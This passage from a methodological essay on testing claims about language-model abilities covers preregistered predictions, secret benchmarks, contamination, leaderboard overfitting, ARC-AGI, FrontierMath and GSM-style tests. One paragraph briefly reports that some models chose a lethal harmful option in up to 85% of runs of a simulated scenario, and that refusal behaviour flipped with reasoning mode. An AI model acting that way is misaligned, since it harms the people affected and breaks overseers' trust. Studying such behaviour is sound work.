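A simple measure of improvement in the ability itself is the gain on matched questions minus the gain on control questions. It is 45 − 2 = 43 points in the second row and 45 − 45 = 0 in the third. If the parties worry that the old model's developer will see the matched questions, they can randomly set aside half for the new model.

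In the second row, the skeptic was right about the old model. But if she claimed that no language model can understand containment, she was wrong, and she can't switch to the narrower claim after the result. She has to state in the registration which claim she is making.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at +0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. As a control, the researchers changed only the subject of the question, asking about "capable AI agents in general". Those answers predicted each model's behavior just as well, at +0.28. The models apparently had some idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular.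 Without the control, the first result would have looked like modest self-knowledge.

### Predicting the size of a failure

Blandfort and Pawar also registered numbers where many researchers would register only a direction. They developed their methods on one part of the data from nine evaluations and held out the rest. Before scoring any predictions on the held-out data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits derived from the first part by fixed rules. One rule set an upper limit by adding 0.10 to the value from the first part. They also drafted what they would say if each prediction failed. Then they scored the held-out data once. Nine outcomes matched what they had registered, one matched partly, and three did not match.

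The three misses show why numbers help:

- They expected frontier models (the most advanced ones) to be no better than smaller models at reporting their own behavior, with a margin of 0.05. The frontier models' advantage was only 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17. Had they registered only "no significant improvement", they could have claimed a success. With the margin in place, they had to admit that a real advantage might exist.
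- They expected models' predictions to fit their own behavior slightly better than other models' behavior, by at most 0.15, and mainly on two evaluations. The overall advantage was 0.02, within the limit, but on those two evaluations it was −0.11 and +0.03, so the pattern behind the number had disappeared.
- They also predicted behavior by running models on newly generated scenarios. On the first part of the data, this worked better by 0.22 when the scenario writer, itself an LLM, had seen the real test questions. On the remainder the gain was −0.01.

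Getting nine of the 13 predictions right is a respectable record, though some limits were generous. For example, the upper limit for one correlation was 0.17, and the result was 0.03. The predictions were also easier than predictions about an unreleased model would have been, because the remaining data came from the same evaluations and models as the first part.

A skeptic can apply the same method to the containment test. The previous section counted any score below 75% as failure, but 74% and 50% are very different results. If she thinks the model has no grasp of containment and is only guessing, she should predict a score between 40% and 60% on 100 two-choice questions, because a guesser will score in that range about 95% of the time. A score of 70% would then count against her theory, even though the model failed the test by the 75% standard. If she thinks the model has a partial, unreliable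 grasp, she can predict 60% to 75%, and she would be wrong if the model did worse. She should also register the gap she expects between scores on the matched and control questions, because that gap measures the difficulty she attributes to missing understanding.

### Predicting failures better than someone with no theory

A skeptic's prediction of failure can be accurate even if their theory contributed nothing to it. Anyone who has used a few chatbots can guess that the next one will make some mistakes on long, unusual problems. If missing understanding explains the mistakes, someone who knows what is missing should predict them better than a person or program with no view about what is missing.

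*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for predicting failures on individual questions. The researchers trained simple statistical programs to predict, from a question's text alone, whether a particular LLM would answer it correctly. They tried twelve kinds of program on each of 41 models, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a program gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Most programs scored close to 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7. Prediction was harder on questions from a different benchmark.

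The low bar should encourage a skeptic. She could take 200 new questions, rank them by how much each depends on the ability she thinks is missing, and register the ranking. If her AUROC on the next model is 0.8 and a program trained on earlier models' errors gets 0.65, her theory has helped her predict where the model fails. If she registers probabilities instead, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For a model that gets 80% of questions right, someone who writes "80%" beside every question will score 0.16. She has to score lower than that to show that she knows which questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

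A harder baseline to beat is the record of earlier models. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the other models' average behavior predicted a given model's accuracy across academic subjects with a correlation of +0.83. A skeptic who predicts that the next model will struggle where the last five did may well be right, but anyone could make the same prediction from the earlier models' results.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to forecast overall benchmark scores from a description of the task and setup, without seeing any of the questions. On 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average result. The researchers also gave 140 of the descriptions to six graduate students and a professor who specialize in the field. These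 experts were off by 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 kept its advantage on newly released papers, where it was off by 14.0 points on 79 results when using web search.

Before registering, a skeptic and a proponent can easily get a baseline by giving the description of their test to a strong LLM and recording its forecast alongside their own. If the skeptic predicts 50%, the LLM predicts 70% and the result is 52%, she has done much better than the baseline. If all three numbers are close together, the result is weak evidence for anyone's theory. Matching the LLM's forecast doesn't necessarily count against her theory, though, because an LLM trained on skeptics' papers may be using that theory. The programs in PredictaBoard provide a cleaner comparison because they learn only from the questions and earlier scores.

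### Marcus's predictions for GPT-4

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, made one of the best-known sets of failure predictions. He published all seven in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022) on December 25, 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. He could not have tuned them on the model, so in this respect he anticipated the protocol of Thomas and colleagues.

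Marcus also explained his predictions. In the version on the Communications of the ACM website, he cited rumors that GPT-4 would have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3. If so, he expected that GPT-4, like GPT-3, would be unable to build internal models of how the world works, and therefore unable to understand things at an abstract level. This explanation includes a claim about understanding and the beginning of a linking assumption, which is more than most forecasts include.

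The table paraphrases the seven predictions. The verdicts are rough because Marcus gave no tests or thresholds.

| Prediction | GPT-4 | Current models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It will make foolish errors that are hard to anticipate | Right | Probably right, but less often |
| 2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable | Right | Doubtful, especially for mathematics |
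| 3. Fluent falsehoods will be common, and safeguards will be both too weak and too strict | Right | Partly right; "common" has no number |
| 4. Other software won't be able to rely on its output | Unclear | Mostly wrong for simple formats |
| 5. It won't be a general intelligence that can take on arbitrary tasks | Right | Disputed |
| 6. Aligning it with human values will remain an unsolved problem | Right | Right |
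| 7. Scaling alone won't produce trustworthy general intelligence, which will need more built-in structure and explicit knowledge | Not a test of GPT-4 | Pending |

Much of the evidence about GPT-4 comes from its developer. In its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model invented facts, made reasoning errors and could still be prompted to break its rules, which covers most of predictions 2, 3 and 6. There is also good support for the claim that its errors would be hard to anticipate. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge in which people barely beat chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. Prediction 4 is harder to score. OpenAI let developers connect GPT-4 to other programs within months, and many did, but Marcus had predicted that the results would not be reliable without saying how many errors he would tolerate.

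For current models the record is more mixed. Models still made foolish errors that depended on format in 2026. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the 100 human reviews as AI-generated when it saw them one at a time with the plain prompt, but 13 when it saw them in batches of ten. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in either format. Mathematics has probably changed the most, since mathematicians such as Mossel now argue about who deserves credit for models' proofs. Safeguards remain erratic. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one kind of question about misbehavior with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off. They also found that some models misbehaved in up to 85% of runs of a simulated scenario where the harmful choice was lethal, though several frontier models rarely misbehaved in tests of this type.

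The study by Thomas and colleagues bears on prediction 4. In it, 381 of the 440 combinations of model, task and configuration gave answers that software could use. Most required only a one-word label, however, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed in all 22 of its combinations, perhaps because the limit on answer length left it too little room to reason. Prediction 5 depends on a definition of general intelligence that Marcus didn't supply. Prediction 7 has no date. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus* reports that he expected the industry to move toward hybrid systems in the coming years, but people can easily disagree about whether an LLM with a calculator and a search engine counts as hybrid.

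Grading his own list in a later set of yearly forecasts, Marcus (2025) wrote that the seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. Most of them did hold for GPT-4, but this is weak evidence for his theory. Many people who were enthusiastic about GPT-4 in 2022 also expected it to invent facts and fall short of general intelligence, so the likelihood ratio for those predictions was close to one. A forecaster with no theory who assumed that GPT-3's faults would persist in milder form would have done about as well. When Marcus reissued the list for GPT-5, he replaced the model's name, trimmed a few lines and left nearly everything else unchanged. He was open about this, but it suggests that the predictions depended little on anything specific to either model.

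His second prediction could have been a proper test. He expected GPT-4 to solve many items from older benchmarks but to make mistakes in longer, more complex scenarios. He could have asked someone else to write 100 physical-reasoning problems, each in a 50-word and a 500-word version, with the same facts deciding the answer in both. He could then have registered that the first public version of GPT-4 would score at least 20 points lower on the long versions, while scores on control questions about a fact stated in the same long texts would drop by less than five points. Someone who expected GPT-4 to be just a better GPT-3 would have had no particular reason to predict those numbers.

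## Test questions kept secret

Preregistration does nothing about a model that has already seen the questions and remembers the answers. For that, testers need a held-out test set.

### Who holds the questions

An organizer outside the developer's company usually pays specialists to write the questions and asks them to keep them secret. The organizer stores the questions and answers, runs the model and publishes the score, along with enough detail for outsiders to know what kind of test it is. For example, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a test of 338 mathematics problems and makes twelve of them public. It also gives the whole prompt and the limit on the model's working, a million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per problem.

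An organizer can also publish a hash of the question file before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing a single character of the file would change the code. When the organizer later releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody swapped in harder or easier ones.

Secret questions are most likely to leak when the model is run on them. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the organizer can run it on servers the developer doesn't control. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The servers failed so often that Epoch had to limit the test to a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers. In contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, entrants submit a program and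 the site runs it on the secret questions with no internet connection.

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls, so the questions have to be sent there. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch's staff gave GPT-5 Pro their problems through the ordinary web app because other programs could not yet access the model. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, and the organizer can withhold the answers, but normally no technical barrier stops the developer from reading the questions. A single advance commitment can still rely on the first run, because the developer can't have trained the model on questions it had not yet received. The developer's later models may have been trained on them.

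### What contamination does to a score

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, deliberately contaminated Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it on 50 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 50% to 82%.

Cao and Zhao then had the retrained model debate the same questions. One model defended the official answer, another argued for an alternative, and a third, which had not seen the official answer, picked the winner. The retrained model won 46% of its debates against its former self. Against the stronger DeepSeek V3 it won 16%, compared with 17% for the original. Cao and Zhao conclude that the model had memorized answers without understanding them better, and that it debated worse than before. Each pair of models met in only about 100 debates, which is too few to establish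 that it debated worse, but the results show no sign of a 32-point improvement.

How much contamination helps depends on the test. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports that even the milder of two contamination recipes raised the same Llama model's score by 8.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 53.8 points on RepliQA, which asks about invented documents. Memory presumably helps most when the model has no other way to know the answer. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a tester who checked its general quality would not have noticed the contamination.

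Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is mostly accidental. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared 13 benchmarks with the text that Meta used to train its first Llama models. For eight of them, more than half of the questions on average counted as contaminated. But contamination doesn't always raise scores. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of the Natural Questions benchmark was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score, while two other benchmarks showed large effects. It couldn't produce a good estimate for MMLU-Pro. Outsiders usually don't have the training data to search, as Meta did, so a skeptic who suspects contamination after the test can rarely say how many points to subtract.

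### What repeated testing gives away

A secret test becomes less reliable over time even if nobody leaks a question, because every score the organizer reports reveals a little about the answers.

Take *n* = 400 two-choice questions, and suppose someone chooses *k* = 100 models in advance, tests them all and reports the best. Some will be lucky. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that any of the *k* scores is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total to 5% and solving for ε gives

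ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

For 100 models the error is about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a single model. Even 10,000 models would raise it only to about 13, because it grows on the order of √(log k / n).

Scores are much less trustworthy when each attempt can depend on the scores before it. Suppose a cheater who can't see the questions submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Each will score close to 50%, give or take 2.5 points. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, he reverses all its answers, so that his sheets are now right about 52% of the time on average. Then he makes a final sheet by taking the majority answer to each question. The small advantages add up:

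| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Final sheet by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 56% | about 65% |
| 400 | about 57% | about 79% |

He has still not read a question, and on new questions he would score 50%. His error grows on the order of √(k / n). For *k* = 100 and *n* = 400, this is 0.5, while √(log k / n) is about 0.11. He gains 15 points rather than 50 because these expressions leave out constant factors. An honest team does something similar, more slowly and without intending to, when it keeps every change that raises its score on the same test.

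Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. The developer can see a set of practice questions, and the organizer keeps another set secret. When the developer submits a model, a program compares its scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the program returns the practice score, which the developer already knew; otherwise it returns the secret score with a small random error added. The program therefore reveals information about the secret questions mainly when a model has been fitted too closely to the practice set, and the organizer can limit how often that happens. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted submissions the method can handle grows only with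 the square of the number of secret questions.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a public leaderboard that changes an entrant's displayed score only when a new submission beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of five points, only about two of the cheater's 100 random answer sheets would score above 55%, and he would learn next to nothing from the others. But he could open more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and that halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. A developer that enters each variant of its model under a new name would create the same problem.

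People making a single commitment can avoid all this by running the secret questions only once.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced this test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. His test consists of colored-grid puzzles, the model for the ConceptARC puzzles described earlier. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects and counting. His linking assumption was that remembering old puzzles would not help much with new ones, so a high score would require learning on the spot.

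ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can practice on the public set. The foundation tests closed models on the semi-private set, so called because its tasks pass through developers' servers. It reserves the private set for the final ranking of programs that run offline on Kaggle. This separation is valuable because entrants make many attempts. In 2025, ARC Prize counted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best entry solved 24% of the private set of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test.

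| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (winner of a 2020 contest) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 5% (general-purpose models) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Keeping the test tasks secret stopped models from memorizing the answers, but developers could still train on the format. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained that version on three quarters of the public training tasks. A year later, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. Those are the colors ARC tasks use for those numbers, but the prompt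 had mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

Neither company broke a rule, since the public tasks exist for practice. But by Chollet's definition, a score counts for less the more practice went into it, and nobody outside these companies knows how much practice their models had. A skeptic who thinks that practice on the format explains the scores can ask for a secret test in a different format. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. It replaces the grid puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Models that had nearly mastered the first version scored below 1% on the third when it came out. That fits the skeptic's explanation, but the games are also harder in other ways, and scores turned out to depend heavily on the harness.

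### One model, one day, two scores

The harness, the software around a model in a test, controls what the model can remember. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model before Astra, had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. OpenAI blamed the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

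Five weeks later, on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

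| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column. At equal effort, the gap is wider in some rows. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without it Astra put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness kept.

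TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The criticism is fair, but the headline overstates it. With nearly the same settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the public games, so most of the difference between the two models remains.

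Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under it. The Provider Adapter's score is better evidence of whether Astra understood the games, because a person whose thoughts vanished after each move would also do badly under the Standard harness. A skeptic can still object that the developer designed the memory.

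Someone who had bet in the spring that no model would pass 80% before 2027, without naming a harness, would have lost on September 3 under one harness but not under another.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its later refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with that statement. It also admitted that one of its predictions had failed. It had expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games the models solved, but at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

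### FrontierMath

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 with original, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The next month OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. It came out afterward that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians hadn't known, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

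Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 problems OpenAI had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. The agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke it. But a company that holds the questions and answers can also test its models on them as often as it likes, without outsiders knowing how many times it has done so.

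The withheld problems allow a partial check. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the original set, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

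If the model had memorized solutions, it should have done better in the left-hand column both times. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is some evidence against gross cheating, but with only 53 withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of less than about 15 points. Stronger evidence came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Tier 4 even though OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems.

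Secrecy also didn't ensure that a solution required the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the reasoning. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Epoch allows web searches, so this was legitimate. Finding the right paper is a useful skill, but it isn't the one the author meant to test.

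Errors in the questions were a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected, and that Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspect problems for mathematicians to check. If the test had been public, outsiders might have found many of these errors sooner.

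| Date | Model | Tier 4 version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | about 5% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Scores jumped between March and June because both the models and the questions improved, and we can't tell from these scores alone how much each contributed. A skeptic who had predicted in March that no model would reach 60% by July could have blamed the loss on the correction. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on who may correct or remove a question, and they should rescore every model on the corrected set.

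In September Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that models had solved every problem at least once across all attempts. Epoch had once suggested on its website that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The last problem to be solved was by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His remark is better evidence about understanding than the score is, but other people can't easily check it while the problem stays secret.

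Epoch has since tried a test with no answers to keep secret, because the problems are unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the 68 problems.

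## Test questions written or generated after the claim

A secret test needs someone to guard it, and each run on a developer's servers exposes it further. Fresh questions need less guarding, because a model can't have memorized something that didn't exist when its training ended. Researchers write new questions to match an old test, turn old questions into templates and change the names and numbers, or have a program generate puzzles at a chosen difficulty. They then check whether scores drop from old questions to new ones, or from easy puzzles to hard ones. Such drops, which skeptics often cite, can have several causes.

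| Method | What a drop may show | What else can cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions that match an old test | The model had been fitted to the old questions | Harder or more ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, chance |
| Templates with changed names and numbers | The model relied on the original wording or numbers | Harder arithmetic, a misleading added detail, chance |
| Puzzles generated at a chosen difficulty | The model's method stops working beyond some size | Answers too long to write out, small slips that add up, unsolvable puzzles |

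### Rebuilding ImageNet

The standard example of building a new test to match an old one comes from computer vision. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, and researchers competed for years to get the best score on the same images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took photos of about the same age from the same website, Flickr, paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category, and kept 10,000. Every model was less accurate on the new photos, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

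With that many images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Developers might have tuned their models to the old images, or the new images might have been harder. Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing models of different ages. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the longest time to tune. The better models actually lost slightly less. A model's new score was roughly 1.11 times its old score minus 20.2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. This is good evidence that tuning hadn't made the newer models' scores misleading, although the researchers concede that they would have missed a loss that was the same for every model.

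That left the images, whose difficulty Recht and colleagues had tried to match using selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photo as an example of its category. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%. The researchers also built two easier versions of the test.

| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
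| To match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected photos per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed incorrectly labeled photos from all three versions, yet the choice of rule moved the average score by 14 points.

The matched version should have been about as hard as the original, but it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Each photo's frequency came from only about ten workers, and the raw Flickr photos were generally poorer than ImageNet's, so many that reached the required frequency did so by chance. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins match two-headed coins on those flips, but not on the next ten. When Engstrom and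 colleagues showed the photos to 40 new workers each, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

This explanation may overlap with ambiguity in the photos. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photos that show several things but have only one accepted answer.

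In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) relabeled 40,000 images from the old and new tests to allow several correct answers, then tested five trained people. The people were equally accurate on both tests, while every model was less accurate on the new one. A skeptic could fairly cite this as evidence of a human ability that the models of the time lacked, but not as evidence that the models had memorized the old images.

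### New problems for an old school test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did the same for GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned earlier. It had been public since 2021, and the best models scored above 95%. Their company, Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from any LLM. In one, the solver must find the price at which Lee should sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24. Another person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. That removed about a third of the 2,108 drafts. More checks left 1,205 problems, which the researchers called GSM1k.

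The new problems appeared to be about as hard as the old GSM8K problems in three checks. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

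The worst-affected models lost 8 points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost points at almost every size, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost hardly any. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, chance would seldom produce a gap above four points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems.

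A skeptic who had predicted that the models could only repeat answers would have been wrong. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. Either the models could reason well enough that having seen the old problems made no difference, or their developers had filtered the training data better. They leaned toward the first because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

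They also made a small advance commitment to publish all the problems once three open models with separate origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. Everyone therefore knew how long the questions would stay fresh.

### Changing the names and numbers

Writing 1,205 good problems is slow, and a template can produce thousands in a moment. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems. In Lee's problem, for example, his name, the number of shares, the price and the profit would become blanks, with a condition to keep the answer a whole number. The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times to get 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models. (Analogy puzzles with altered alphabets, which come up later under adversarial collaboration, rest on the same idea.)

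Scores varied from one test to the next even though the reasoning steps stayed the same. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini's gap was about 15 points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of its scores on the variants. In another version, the researchers added a detail that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In Lee's problem, such a detail could be three shares he had bought in another company. The added details lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

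*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) objects to the statistics and argues for basic statistical analysis, as does *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). The claim about variation between tests is the easiest to check. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart, so chance alone can explain gaps of 12 and 15 points.

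The result for 21 of 25 models is harder to dismiss. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,200 tries. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original problems, so if those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers, most of the models would have scored higher on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models' arithmetic held up, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

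The largest drops in score from adding irrelevant details are far too big to be luck. A model might fail because it doesn't follow the logic, or because it assumes that every detail in a problem is there for a reason. The models still struggled when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave them several solved examples, including some with similar irrelevant details, which weakens the second explanation. But pupils make the same assumption, so we would need their scores on the same altered problems to tell how far the models differ from people.

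*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out that people still commonly cite the original paper. The newest models in that paper are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, from 2024. It is reasonable evidence about the models it tested, but a skeptic who wants to extend its findings to current models should predict a drop in accuracy and then run the templates on them.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

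In June 2025, an Apple team that included four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles that a program can make larger or smaller. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and getting a group across a river in a small boat. The models had to write out every move.

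The researchers compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with similar models that don't. For example, they ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this thinking, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. VentureBeat reports that the reasoning models did less thinking as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, and that the Apple team took this as a sign of giving up. Many readers concluded that Apple had shown these models don't reason at all.

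Critics replied within days. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767. One critic on X argued that no model could score above zero beyond 13 disks, because none could write that much. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen and Claude Opus, 2025) developed this objection. Alex Lawsen, an independent researcher, credited Anthropic's model with most of the writing. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, which should never have counted. But scores had already collapsed by ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves and fit comfortably within the models' output limits.

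Small slips could explain some of the failures at that size. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability, and one wrong move ruins the solution:

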